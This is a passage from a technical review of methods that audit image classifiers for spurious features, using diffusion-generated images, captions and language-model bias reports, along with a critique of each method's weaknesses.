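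$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_c - \sum_i \log s_i.$$

The added term depends only on BERT, so its signal doesn't have to travel through the diffusion model and the classifier.

Comparing words by their average loss prevents a single unusually low loss from making a word the pseudo-label. Suppose the current pseudo-label is "tree", with a loss of 0.9. The word "piano" came up once with a loss of 2.5 and now, because of unusual noise, comes up with 0.3. Its average is 1.4, so "tree" stays. If "snow" has come up three times with losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, its average is 0.5, so it replaces "tree".

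The search can move past the first decent word despite the pseudo-labels. For "patio", Carnemolla et al. list the words that successively held the position, including "head", "book", "man", "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". But the example also shows a problem for audits. Crowd workers had judged all five top features of "patio" spurious, yet a search that ends on the class name will mostly generate images of patios. Even if the classifier relies heavily on things around a patio, the best single word would still be "patio".

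### How much each part contributes

To compare prompts, Carnemolla and colleagues generate 100 images from each and compute an activation score, the share of those images that the robust ResNet-50 assigns to the target class. They use 30 ImageNet classes, 15 whose top five features in Salient ImageNet are all spurious and 15 whose top five are all core. The scores below are averages in percent.

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
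|---|---|---|---|
| One word, no pseudo-labels | 11.13 | 36.33 | 23.73 |
| One word, with pseudo-labels | 34.00 | 53.86 | 43.93 |
| Several words, no pseudo-labels | 15.53 | 8.13 | 11.83 |
| Several words, with pseudo-labels | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |
| Class name only | 43.06 | 86.40 | 64.73 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 | 59.87 |
| Captions of DiffExplainer's pictures | 33.20 | 47.66 | about 40 |

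Pseudo-labels matter most when there are several blanks. Six blanks give the search many more combinations to try, and without the extra pseudo-label loss it does worse than with a single word. Adding the loss raises the six-blank score from 11.83 to 75.43 and nearly doubles the single-word score.

The plain class name is the most important baseline because it needs no search. DEXTER beats it by about 11 points overall, but almost all of the gain comes from the spurious classes. On the core classes the two are within 1.5 points of each other, because a picture of a tiger already gets the label "tiger" 100 times out of 100. This is what one would expect if the search added surroundings that the classifier needs, but the evidence is thin. On the spurious classes the gain is 20 points, but scores vary widely from class to class, with standard deviations of 31 and 39 points. The standard error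 of the gain is therefore about 13 points if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. Both sets cover the same 15 classes, so a test on the paired differences would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

The last row of the table measures how well captions of the soft prompts' images work as new prompts, not how well the soft prompts themselves work. The low score may mean that the captions lost what triggered the classifier, which is a drawback for anyone who needs a description, but it is weak evidence about how well DiffExplainer's vectors work.

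Carnemolla and colleagues also tested BERT on eight classes with more than one adjustable vector. The average score was 87.75 with one vector, 59.75 with three, 73.75 with five and 44.50 with ten. They think more vectors dilute an already weak signal from the classifier.

### Steering the noise as well

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, steer the generator in a third way. Instead of looking for one prompt that works with any noise, they look for one picture. The search adjusts the starting noise $z_T$ and, separately for each denoising step $t$, the encoded prompt $C_t$ and the encoded empty prompt $\varnothing_t$. The empty prompt plays a role because Stable Diffusion estimates the noise twice in each step, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference. With $\epsilon$ for the estimate and $w$ for the degree of exaggeration (3 in these experiments),

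$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(C_t) + w\,\big(\epsilon(C_t) - \epsilon(\varnothing_t)\big).$$

The procedure generates images with a denoising method that adds no randomness after the start, so the same inputs always produce the same image. The objective can be anything computable from the image, such as a class probability or the response of one neural feature. The chain of 25 denoising steps is too long to keep in memory, so the procedure recomputes intermediate results as needed.

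With Stable Diffusion 1.4 at its usual resolution, the search can adjust about 3 million numbers, more than the 786,432 pixel values of the picture, so the adversarial noise of the pixel search could return. Augustin and colleagues rely mainly on the diffusion model to prevent this, since denoising tends to remove such patterns. As a further safeguard, before each adjustment they average the loss over 16 random crops of the picture, each with some noise added. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions has little effect on this average.

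The freedom is useful when the target has no obvious name. Augustin and colleagues searched for pictures that one classifier confidently assigns to a class and another doesn't. They compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a CLIP model that labels a picture by finding the class name whose text vector lies closest. They found that the CLIP model classifies waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". They then looked up real photographs of these things in a large web collection, and the CLIP model made the same errors on them. It gave two waffle photographs a probability of 1.00 for "waffle iron", while the other classifier gave them 0.18 and 0.02.

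The same method can start from a photograph. Crowd workers had marked one neural feature for "fiddler crab" as spurious, and it seems to respond to sand. Augustin and colleagues took test photographs of fiddler crabs and changed the background to strengthen or weaken this feature, with a penalty on changes to the crab. In one photograph, the classifier's probability for "fiddler crab" rose from 0.93 to 0.99 with more sand, or fell to 0.04 with the sand removed. Singla and Feizi's feature attack drove the same feature's response higher (9.76 against 5.74), but the probability for "fiddler crab" fell to 0.00 because the picture had turned into an artificial pattern.

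Each DiG-IN run produces one picture and no prompt, so one has to repeat the search from different noise to learn whether a pattern recurs. The search also needs a starting prompt, which for a class is the class name. This makes the object more likely to stay in the picture, so an auditor looking for pictures without the object may do better with DiffExplainer's blank vector.

### Choices that shape the result

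**Class output or neural feature.** Maximising the class output shows the auditor directly what raises it, but a single search tends to find only one trigger. Maximising the top five neural features one by one finds more. However, a feature often contributes to several classes, as the mountain feature does to "ski" and "valley", so the image that maximises it may be unrelated to the class under inspection. DiffExplainer therefore maximises the sum of the class's log-probability and the feature's response. When DEXTER compares ordinary classifiers, it ranks features by their weights alone, because the average response that Singla and Feizi multiply by the weight requires training images. Its top five can therefore include a feature that has a large weight but rarely responds to photographs of the class.

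**Vectors or words.** Carnemolla and colleagues showed 100 crowd workers generated pictures next to photographs with heatmaps and asked in what way the picture resembled the marked region. The workers chose shape, texture or colour more often for DiffExplainer, and meaning or context more often for DEXTER, which also received fewer "none" answers. This fits how the methods work, since DiffExplainer uses vectors, which can encode a texture that has no name, and DEXTER uses words. A word can also be too broad to tell features apart. DiG-IN describes four neural features in one network that all respond to water. Each has an average response between 12.66 and 18.21 on the pictures made for it, and none of the other three gets above 2.67 on those pictures, so the word "water" misses the differences between them.

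**One word or several.** Several words trigger the classifier much more often than one, but it is then unclear which of the six is responsible. DEXTER uses single words for neural features and several for its written reports on a class. To find more than one single-word trigger, Carnemolla's group runs the search several times and excludes the words found in earlier runs. This is an easy way to guard against a search that ends on the class name, which an auditor could also exclude from the start.

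DiffExplainer judges a feature by 10 pictures, while DEXTER measures how often a prompt triggers the class on 100 and writes its reports from 50. If the true rate is 60%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with 10 pictures and about 5 with 100. Carnemolla's group generated 100 pictures three times from the same final prompts for eight classes, and the scores barely changed. The least stable, "volleyball", varied by 2.5 points around 55. However, this test repeated only the image generation and not the prompt search, which is where Pennisi's group saw the instability.

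DEXTER also selects the 50 pictures for its reports, keeping only those that the classifier assigns to the class. An element in all 50 may therefore have no effect on the classification, and checking this requires the rejected pictures too. If snow is as common among the rejected pictures, it probably didn't affect the classifier's decision.

An alternative to generating images is to look at the training images with the highest response, as the crowd workers did. Augustin and colleagues compared these with images generated to maximise the response, and with images generated from a plain prompt containing the best-scoring object name. The table gives the response of three neural features to two images of each kind.

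| Feature | Top training images | Plain prompt | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 494 | 7.95 and 7.24 | 0.02 and 2.12 ("water") | 17.61 and 16.42 |
| 798 | 5.84 and 5.31 | 0.81 and 0.35 ("water") | 10.66 and 12.83 |
| 90 | 7.57 and 5.89 | 0.23 and 2.51 ("hill") | 7.90 and 15.13 |

A real photograph usually shows several things at once, while a generated image isolates the one the classifier responds to. But an output twice as high as any photograph produces also means that the network is operating outside its normal range. It seems best to look at both kinds of image when the training images are available. DEXTER was built for cases where they aren't, and only generated images can be used.

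### What the generator adds on its own

A diffusion model has biases of its own, which it learns from its training images. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a network to tell which of three large web collections an image came from. It was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then trained a separate diffusion model on each collection and repeated the test on generated images. The network was still right 77.6% of the time, so the generated images keep most of the features that identify their collection.

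Suppose a classifier recognises dog sleds entirely by the dogs. The search finds "huskies", and Stable Diffusion draws them in snow because photographs of huskies on the web often have snow in them. Nothing in the objective removes the snow, since it doesn't lower the probability. A description of these images in an audit will therefore mention snow, even though it has no effect on the classifier. Generating more images from new noise doesn't help, because the generator tends to add snow whatever the noise.

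The generator can also leave things out, and a search can't find a cue that the generator can't draw. Stable Diffusion, for example, has probably seen few of the hospital tags that misled the pneumonia detector. It can be hard to tell whether the generator or the classifier is at fault. The class-name prompts "A picture of a puck", "a picture of a balance beam" and "a picture of a howler monkey" all have an activation score of 0. The robust ResNet-50 may need an ice rink to recognise a puck, or Stable Diffusion may draw something else for "puck", which is also the name of a character in Shakespeare. Someone has to look at the pictures to find out which.

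Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether such upstream biases distort their results. They planted a misleading first pseudo-label, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and ran the search as usual. With the planted label, the activation score was 65.3 on the spurious classes and 88.4 on the core classes, compared with 63.0 and 87.6 without it. They conclude that the optimisation corrects upstream bias.

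The test supports only the narrower claim that the search recovers from a bad starting word. BERT, CLIP and Stable Diffusion were the same in both conditions, so any bias in them affected both scores equally. The activation score also can't detect the husky problem, because irrelevant snow doesn't lower it. Testing for generator bias would require running the search on the same classifier with a generator trained on different pictures, and checking whether it finds the same cues.

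The DEXTER paper tests four ImageNet classifiers and reports that "jeep" was biased in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the robust one. The generator was the same for both, so the difference must come from the classifiers or from chance in the search. "Baseball player" was biased in all four, which the paper interprets as a sign of bias in the dataset. That may be right, but all four searches also used the same generator and captioning model, and a bias in either would produce the same agreement.

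### Whether maximising pictures reflect normal behaviour

All of these methods assume that an image that produces an extreme response shows how the network treats ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) challenge this assumption for feature visualisation, another name for activation maximisation. They built circuits into networks to make the visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to the networks' behaviour on natural images. Someone who wanted to hide a spurious feature from an auditor could in principle do the same.

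They also found that ordinary, untampered networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images. And they proved that the set of functions one can reliably understand from feature visualisations is extremely small and doesn't include neural networks in general. A maximum reveals so little because units that behave very differently can share it. For example, one unit might output 10 for a bird feeder and 0 for everything else, while another outputs 10 for a feeder, 9 for red flowers and 8 for red cars. The same picture maximises both, but an auditor would want to treat them very differently.

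It is unclear how far this applies to diffusion-generated pictures. They look far more like photographs than the classic visualisations do, so the network probably processes them more normally, but DiG-IN's responses of 17, where photographs reach 8, suggest that some gap remains. The argument about the maximum applies whatever the pictures look like, but it matters less for a harmful spurious feature. The auditor claims only that flowers can trigger "bee", and one kind of trigger is enough to establish that. The waffle photographs show how to check such a claim without relying on generated pictures.

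Geirhos and colleagues propose comparing how the network processes the two kinds of image as a sanity check, which would also work here. An auditor could run generated flowers and real photographs of flowers through the classifier and compare its responses layer by layer. If the responses differ from the early layers on and become similar only at the output, the label "bee" on the generated flowers is weak evidence about how the classifier labels real ones.

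## Turning the images into text

The search produces pictures, but an auditor needs words to compare them with the expected concepts. A person could write the descriptions, and looking through 50 pictures for one class takes only a minute or two, but an audit of all 1,000 ImageNet classes would involve 50,000 pictures. Automatic methods take the words from the optimised prompt, from a caption for each picture, from keywords that recur in many captions, or from a report that a language model writes from all the captions.

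### The prompt as a description

A search over real words already produces a description. Carnemolla and colleagues use DEXTER's words directly to find groups of photographs that a classifier handles badly. For a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds, four runs per class gave "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. None of the eight words names a bird, which indicates that the classifier relies on the background. For blond hair in a classifier of celebrity faces, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

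They also tried a version that needs less computation, which takes the five or ten words a single run sampled most often. These words were worse at sorting photographs into the right groups. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false assignments. On the harder of the two classes it was 0.66 and 0.67 for these words, compared with 0.76 for separate runs. This is probably because BERT can make a word come up often regardless of the classifier's response to the picture.

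Using the prompt as an image's description avoids captioning errors, but the prompt describes what the generator was asked to draw, not what it drew. If Stable Diffusion puts snow around every husky, the prompt "huskies" leaves out the snow. The prompt also can't show that an object is missing. "Harbor" may produce pictures with or without gulls, and one has to look at them to know.

### DEXTER's captions and report

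DEXTER bases its written reports on captions of the 50 pictures that the classifier assigned to the target class during a search of up to 5,000 steps. GPT-4o mini, a small vision-language model from OpenAI, writes the captions. A separate call to the same model writes the report from the class name and the captions, without the pictures.

Carnemolla and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2 to reduce hallucination, meaning statements about things that aren't in the picture. Temperature controls how often a language model picks a word other than the most probable one, and at 0.2 it rarely does. This makes the captions more repeatable, but if the most probable word is wrong, the model will choose it nearly every time.

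The captioner's instructions are to write the most accurate and detailed description possible, in one short sentence that includes all the key attributes. The caption should mention only what is visible, avoid poetic language and leave out anything irrelevant. The prompt with each picture is just to describe the image, so the captioner doesn't know the target class and can't add it to the caption because it's the expected answer.

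Two of these rules affect what an audit can find. If the subject is a person, the captioner has to describe their ethnicity and age, so these attributes reach the report whenever the images show people. But glasses, hands or lighting reach it only if the captioner treats them as important. The instruction doesn't mention gender, although gender was the bias that Carnemolla's group planted to test the reports. Gender probably reaches the report anyway, because captions of people usually contain "man" or "woman".

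The rule against irrelevant details is riskier. The captioner has to decide what is relevant without knowing anything about the classifier, and a spurious feature is often something a sensible person would leave out, such as a metal tag at the edge of an X-ray.

The report instruction describes how the pictures were produced and directs the model to identify the key attributes the classifier uses for the class. The report has to include a hypothesis about bias and end by declaring the class biased or not biased, with reasons. The instruction doesn't define "biased", require a count of the captions that mention an attribute, or list what pictures of the class should contain, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about the class.

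Unlike a list of words, a report can group "husky", "malamute" and "sled dog" as one cue, and it can record that a sled is missing from all 50 captions. The prompt search takes about ten minutes per class on the group's hardware, while generating 100 pictures and writing the report takes about 15 seconds, so an auditor has time for longer captions, or several per picture.

### Keywords from the captions of mistakes

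*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, Bias-to-Text (B2T), that uses real photographs. The captioning model ClipCap captions each photograph of a class that the classifier gets wrong, and a keyword program extracts up to 20 words or short phrases from all the captions together. Counting the most frequent words gives much the same list.

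Many of these keywords are useless, since "bird" turns up in the captions of bird photographs whether or not the classifier got them right. B2T therefore ranks them with CLIP. Write $D_{\text{wrong}}$ for the photographs of the class that the classifier gets wrong and $D_{\text{correct}}$ for those it gets right. The CLIP score of keyword $a$ is

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}),$$

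where

$$\text{sim}(a, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} f_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot f_{\text{text}}(a)$$

is the average similarity between the keyword's text vector and the image vectors. All vectors have length 1, so each similarity lies between −1 and 1. The scores in the paper go up to 7, so Kim and colleagues have apparently multiplied them by 100.

For example, ClipCap often uses the phrase "biological species", which appears among the keywords for misclassified waterbirds. It scores only −0.11 because it fits the correctly classified waterbirds just as well, whereas "forest" scores 2.12. For blond hair, "man" has the highest score, 1.22. The classifier recognises 86.0% of blond people overall but only 38.2% in the photographs associated with "man". The ranking isn't perfect, as "player" scores only 0.42 although accuracy on its photographs is even lower, at 27.8%.

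A B2T keyword describes what the misclassified photographs have in common, which is often the opposite of the spurious feature. The classifier fails on blond men because it treats being a woman as evidence of blond hair, so B2T returns "man" where DEXTER's search returned "woman". The keyword can also reveal a spurious feature of a different class. For "ant" in ImageNet, one of the top keywords is "flower", because the classifier labels ants on flowers as bees. Pennisi and colleagues, who had no photographs of mistakes, got flowers when they maximised "bee" on other classifiers. The agreement between such different methods is decent evidence that the link between bees and flowers comes from the data.

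B2T needs labelled photographs because it has to know which ones the classifier got wrong. DEXTER's pictures have no correct label. If the classifier assigns a generated picture of huskies in snow to "dog sled", someone has to check whether the picture contains a sled before calling that right or wrong. Labels can also be wrong, and some of the mistakes that B2T explains are bees that ImageNet labels "fly", where the classifier was right. B2T also can't find a feature that causes no mistakes in the collection, such as the hummingbird feeder.

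The idea behind the CLIP score works without labels, though. An auditor could generate pictures from one prompt, split them by whether the classifier assigns them to the target class, and score each keyword by how much better it matches the accepted pictures than the rejected ones. If Stable Diffusion added snow to every picture, "snow" would then score about 0. To do this, DEXTER would have to caption the rejected pictures too.

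### What captions leave out

How much a caption omits depends on the kind of content. For *What Is a Good Caption?*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 11,000 images and videos and had people check one element in each, such as an object, its colour or its position relative to another object. They compared a model's free captions with its answers to direct questions about the same elements. The table gives the results, in percent, for GPT-4o, the larger relative of DEXTER's captioner.

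| Element | Caption mentions this kind of element | Caption gets it right | Direct question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 96.0 | 83.8 | 94.5 |
| Number of objects | 44.5 | 30.0 | 47.2 |
| Colour of the object | 73.5 | 64.7 | 72.5 |
| Position relative to another object | 61.6 | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| Scene | 88.2 | 84.6 | 84.5 |
| Written text | 88.8 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Style | 100.0 | 90.0 | 79.3 |

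Captions are fairly reliable for scenes, so they should help to find features such as snow or water. They are poor for numbers and positions. GPT-4o's captions omitted or misstated 34.7% of the positions that it described correctly when asked, a failure that Liu and colleagues call "know but cannot tell". Geirhos and colleagues built a classifier that told stars from moons by the corner they were in. Captions would probably miss that feature, since people rarely mention which corner a star is in.

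Random omissions matter less than these figures suggest. If a cue is in all 50 pictures and the captioner mentions it 84% of the time, about 42 captions contain it. The problem is a cue that the captioner systematically leaves out as unimportant. If it mentions a small tag in one picture out of 25, only two of the 50 captions will include the tag, and the report writer will probably ignore it.

Captions also describe texture too coarsely. A caption can call a picture "a wooden surface", but there are no ordinary words for the exact grain that triggers the classifier, just as the word "water" couldn't separate DiG-IN's four water features.

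Short captions make these problems worse. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to caption 657 images, then had a text-only language model answer about 50 questions per image from the caption alone. When asked for a very short caption, the models wrote 21 words on average. Asking for a detailed description raised the average length to 317 words and the average score by 33.8 points. Asking for even longer captions, which averaged 471 words, added only 0.35 points.

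The scores make short captions look more informative than they are, because the text-only model gets $1/K + 0.05$ points on a question with $K$ options for answering that the caption doesn't contain the information. With four options, that is 0.30 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5 with short captions and 90.1 with long ones. If every question had four options, the text-only model could reach 54.5 by answering only 35% of them correctly and saying that the caption lacks the information for the rest.

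DEXTER prompts for a caption of one short sentence, which is closer to 21 words than to 317. Its instruction to include all key attributes may help, but one short sentence can't hold 300 words of detail. Fifty detailed captions would total about 16,000 words, which current models can handle.

Yang and colleagues found that listing everything a caption should cover, in order to prevent omissions, often makes the caption worse. When they gave models such a list, scores fell in 23 of 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average. The models tended to fill in the list like a form, with a few words for each item. Asking a separate question about each item avoids this.

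### What captions invent

The standard measures of hallucination compare the objects in a caption with those in the picture. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) gives them as

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects in the picture}}.$$

Suppose a picture shows a dog, a sled, snow, a tree and a rope. A caption that mentions only the dog and the snow has no invented objects and a recall of 40%. A caption that mentions all five and adds a driver who isn't there has a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 17% and a recall of 100%.

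A model can improve its hallucination rate by saying less. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examined models tuned on preferred and rejected answers to make them hallucinate less. For three of them, cutting off the untuned model's captions early reproduced most of the improvement. The paper covers only everyday photographs and one older base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it makes a good case for reporting recall alongside hallucination. A measure can also favour wordy captions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against measuring hallucination by checking whether a caption mentions a given object, since wordy captions pass more often whatever else they make up.

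For an audit, the second caption in the dog-sled example is better. An invented driver leads to one unnecessary test, which will probably show that drivers have no effect on the classifier. If the caption leaves out the rope, nobody will test the rope. So choosing a captioner for its low hallucination rate can be a mistake. CaptionQA's scoring also favours a less detailed caption over a misleading one, which is reasonable for most uses but not for an audit.

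When a captioner makes something up, it does more damage if it misnames the feature that matters. Kim and colleagues ran B2T on photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels. ClipCap captioned one wardrobe, from a Tanzanian household living on $32 a month, as a cave "full of surprises". "Cave" became the top keyword for misclassified wardrobes, with a score of 1.83. Kim and colleagues attribute this to wardrobes in poorer households often standing in dark places that look like caves. That seems plausible, but an auditor who took the keyword literally would test the classifier on photographs of caves and learn nothing about wardrobes.

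This gets worse the further a picture is from ordinary photographs. ClipCap captioned chest X-rays with phrases such as "broken nose", and satellite images with "city from the air", which is correct but useless. ClipCap is an old model, and current ones make fewer errors of this kind. But the pictures that maximise a classifier's output can also be strange. One might show something halfway between a padlock and a plank, and a captioner will tend to name it after the nearest familiar object. The caption benchmarks above don't include pictures from an activation search, so the error rate on these pictures could be higher than on those benchmarks.

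### When the report writer expects bias

Carnemolla's group tested its reports on two classifiers that separate faces of people aged 20 to 29 from faces of people aged 50 to 59. One was trained on data with equal numbers of men and women, and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one.

The report on the biased classifier's younger class lists skin tone, idealised facial features and gender as possible biases. Gender, the planted bias, comes last, and the report calls it a "slight focus". The skin tone finding may reflect a real effect, a tendency of Stable Diffusion, or the instruction to describe ethnicity. Captioning the same pictures without that instruction would at least show whether the instruction is the cause.

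For the balanced classifier, the report on the younger class finds no significant bias. The report on the older class also says it isn't inherently biased, but then describes potential biases in facial expression because too many faces look serious. Two reports are not much evidence, but they fit what one would expect from an instruction that requires a hypothesis about bias, because a language model given 50 captions can always find some attribute that isn't evenly distributed.

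The reports also give causes that can't be seen in the pictures. According to the report on the biased classifier's older class, the faces look too young, and the classifier may have absorbed societal standards that equate youth with attractiveness. The captions might support the observation about young faces, but they can't support the explanation, since the report writer has no information about the classifier's training.

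The reports can also be vague. To test them on 30 ImageNet classes, Carnemolla and colleagues had a language model extract the concrete visual cues from each. For "space bar" it returned grid layouts with framed artworks and black-and-white imagery, even though the class should show a keyboard. But for "volleyball" the cues included "variety of scenarios", for "bubble" they were "whimsical themes", and for "magnetic compass" they included "craftsmanship and design". They had instructed the model to extract tangible things that can appear in a picture, but "variety of scenarios" describes a difference between pictures, so no single picture can contain it.

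### Checks that catch these errors

Pooling keywords from several captioners finds more candidates than using one. Kim and colleagues ran B2T with five captioning models. All five produced "man" for blond hair, "forest" and "bamboo" for waterbirds, and "beach" for landbirds, so the strongest cues don't depend on the choice of model. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because captioning models learn from similar web data and can share blind spots. Finer keywords varied, with "boat" from four models, "woods" from two, and "rainforest" and "lake" from one each.

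DEXTER withholds the class name during captioning but gives it to the report writer. An auditor could withhold it for longer by first asking for a list of recurring elements under a neutral label such as "class A", then comparing that list with the expected concepts. If "keyboard" appears in the report on "space bar" only when the writer knows the name, it came from the name and not from the pictures.

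The auditor can ask a vision-language model directly whether each expected concept and each suspected cue is in the picture. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) tests answers to such questions with POPE and free captions with CHAIR, and a model that does well on one may not do well on the other. Models also tend to say yes when asked about things that would fit the scene, so the auditor should include questions about plausible objects that are known to be absent. If the model reports a sled in 10% of pictures known to contain none, then reports of a sled in 12% of the generated pictures could be due to the same error.

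The same questions work for the pictures the classifier rejected. If the answers show snow in 45 of 50 accepted pictures and 44 of 50 rejected ones, but huskies in 48 accepted and only 15 rejected, probably only the huskies affect the classifier's decision.

**A program can check the report's claims.** *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. It has a language model propose suspicious patterns from small batches of examples, because models hallucinate more over long inputs. For each pattern, the model also has to write a short function that returns true or false for any text, so a program can count exactly how often the pattern occurs. The same approach would work for captions. If a report claims that female subjects predominate, a program can count the captions that mention a woman. This removes claims that the captions don't support, but it can't correct errors in the captions.

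*SPELUNKA* (2026) combines several of these ideas to find unexpected associations in vision-language models. It uses a language model to turn image captions with an unrestricted vocabulary into candidate associations, then checks which features predict whether the audited model retrieves an image for a query. According to the paper, it often beats other methods at this prediction and needs no labelled subgroups or manual inspection. Like B2T, it compares two sets of images, but it splits them by the audited model's behaviour, so it doesn't need correct labels.

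All of these checks will miss a cue that every captioner ignores and nobody thinks to ask about. A person looking at the pictures can still notice the same odd mark in the same corner of each one, even without a word for it. Looking at ten pictures per class takes perhaps 20 seconds, or about five and a half hours for all of ImageNet.

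## Comparing the descriptions with what the class should contain

An auditor can learn little from a caption that mentions wooden boards until they decide what a picture of a padlock should show. Auditors can reasonably disagree about this, since padlocks often hang on wooden doors. Writing down the expected concepts before looking at any generated pictures helps, because afterwards it's tempting to expand the list to cover whatever the search produced.

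### Writing the list

For "dog sled", the list could have three groups of entries:

- names, meaning the class name, its synonyms and perhaps one broader word ("dog sled", "dogsled", "sled");
- parts that belong to the object ("runners", "handlebar");
- acceptable settings, in which the object normally appears ("snow", "forest trail").

If a caption mentions the class name or a part of the object, the object is probably in the picture. If it mentions an expected setting, that shows only that the surroundings are normal for the class. Anything else that recurs in the captions counts as an unexpected cue, which means only that it isn't on the list of what the class should contain.

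Names are the easiest group, because ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to broader and narrower ones. WordNet lists "terrace" as a synonym for the class "patio". It also separates the meanings of a word, which helps with ImageNet's two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Broader words need more care. "Sled" is an acceptable match for "dog sled", but "vehicle" is a few links further up, and accepting it would make a caption about a parked car count as describing a dog sled.

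WordNet doesn't record where things usually appear, but a language model can quickly suggest settings and parts for any class. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) used one to list likely spurious cues instead of what the class should contain. They asked GPT-4 for 32 objects and background elements that often appear in pictures of a class, then filtered the suggestions. The filters remove parts of the object, such as "screen" for "laptop", and things that an object detector can't easily find, such as "sunlight". They also remove any suggestion that shares a word with the class name, which rightly removes "laptop screen" for "laptop" but would also remove "dog" for "dog sled". Other language models, such as Gemini, proposed many of the same cues, so the choice of model doesn't seem to matter much, although models trained on similar text may also share omissions.

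Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, extract keywords from captions of the training images, have a language model remove those that refer to a class, and use WordNet to remove any it missed. The remaining keywords are candidate spurious cues. The filter removes keywords related to any class, not only the one being inspected, which seems too strict for ImageNet. ImageNet has classes for huskies and malamutes, so the filter would remove both as candidate cues for "dog sled". An auditor should compare the captions only with the list for the class being inspected.

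A person still needs to correct a language model's draft, especially its list of parts. For example, the other keys on a keyboard aren't parts of the space bar. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi note in *Hard ImageNet* that these keys take up more of the picture and have more detail than the plain bar, which makes them easier to recognise. If the draft listed "keys" as a part, an auditor would clear a classifier that had never learned to find the space bar.

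An auditor can match the captions against the list using the kind of table that *SPELUNKA* describes. A language model extracts every object, descriptor and setting from each caption, and a program fills in a table with one row per picture and one column per item, writing 1 if the caption mentions the item and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of each column is the number of captions that mention that item. This only works if the items are small enough. An example prompt in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024) has "seagull flying over the ocean" as a single concept, but an auditor would want "seagull" and "ocean" in separate columns because one is the object and the other a setting.

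### Four possible outcomes

The auditor needs to know whether each picture that the classifier assigns to the class contains the object, and whether it contains an unexpected cue. The two answers give four possible groups, and Hosseini and colleagues sort photographs into the same groups to study vision-language models.

| | No unexpected cue | Unexpected cue |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | The classifier accepts the object in normal surroundings. It may have other triggers that the search didn't reach. | The cue may help the classifier, or the generator may have added it. |
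| Object missing | A listed setting may be enough to trigger the class, the captioner may have overlooked the object, or the trigger may have no name. | The cue is probably a harmful spurious feature, at least on generated pictures. |

A missing object is a bad sign whether or not the picture contains an unexpected cue. Snow is an expected setting for a dog sled, but a classifier that labels an empty snowfield "dog sled" has still made a mistake. When a picture shows a cue without the object, an auditor can look for real photographs of the same kind, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with feeders without hummingbirds.

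Pictures with both the object and a cue are the hardest to interpret, because they don't show which of the two the classifier needs. Pictures that lack one or both help to separate them, as in an example from Hosseini and colleagues. The vision-language model Llama-3.2 recognised a fire hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes, but only 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported hydrants about seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random pictures without one.

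The same weakness affects the models that fill in the table. Hosseini and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which writes DEXTER's captions. On a collection of everyday photographs, it recognised objects 88.0% of the time with a typical companion in the picture and 67.6% of the time without one. It reported absent objects 26 times as often when the companion was present. These figures use the cue with the largest effect for each object, so the effect of an average cue is smaller. Still, a team of dogs in snow could make the model report a sled that isn't there. Warning the model about such cues in the prompt made little difference. These errors also make the classifier look better, because they move pictures from "object missing" to "object present".

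An auditor can correct for this by testing the model on pictures with known content. Write $a$ for the share of pictures with a sled in which the model reports one, $h$ for the share of pictures without a sled in which it reports one anyway, and $m$ for the share of generated pictures in which it reports one. If $s$ is the true share of generated pictures with a sled, then $m = s\,a + (1-s)\,h$, and so

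$$s = \frac{m - h}{a - h}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ is 0.90, $h$ is 0.10, and the model reports a sled in 10 of 50 pictures, so $m$ is 0.20. Then $s$ is 0.125, or about six of the 50 pictures. The auditor has to measure $h$ on pictures of dogs in snow, because false reports would be much rarer on random pictures, so the correction would be too small.

### DiffExplainer's test for a missing object

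DiffExplainer checks for the object without any captions. Pennisi and colleagues apply the test separately to each of the five neural features that contribute most to a class:

1. They generate ten pictures that raise both the class probability and the response of the feature.
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text describes, receives the class name and draws boxes around the matches.
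3. SAM, a segmentation model, outlines the object inside each box pixel by pixel.
4. For each picture, they divide the number of object pixels by the number of all pixels, which gives a share $r_i$, and average the ten shares.
5. If the average is below a threshold $\delta$, the feature counts as spurious, and otherwise as core:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i, \qquad \text{spurious if } \bar r < \delta.$$

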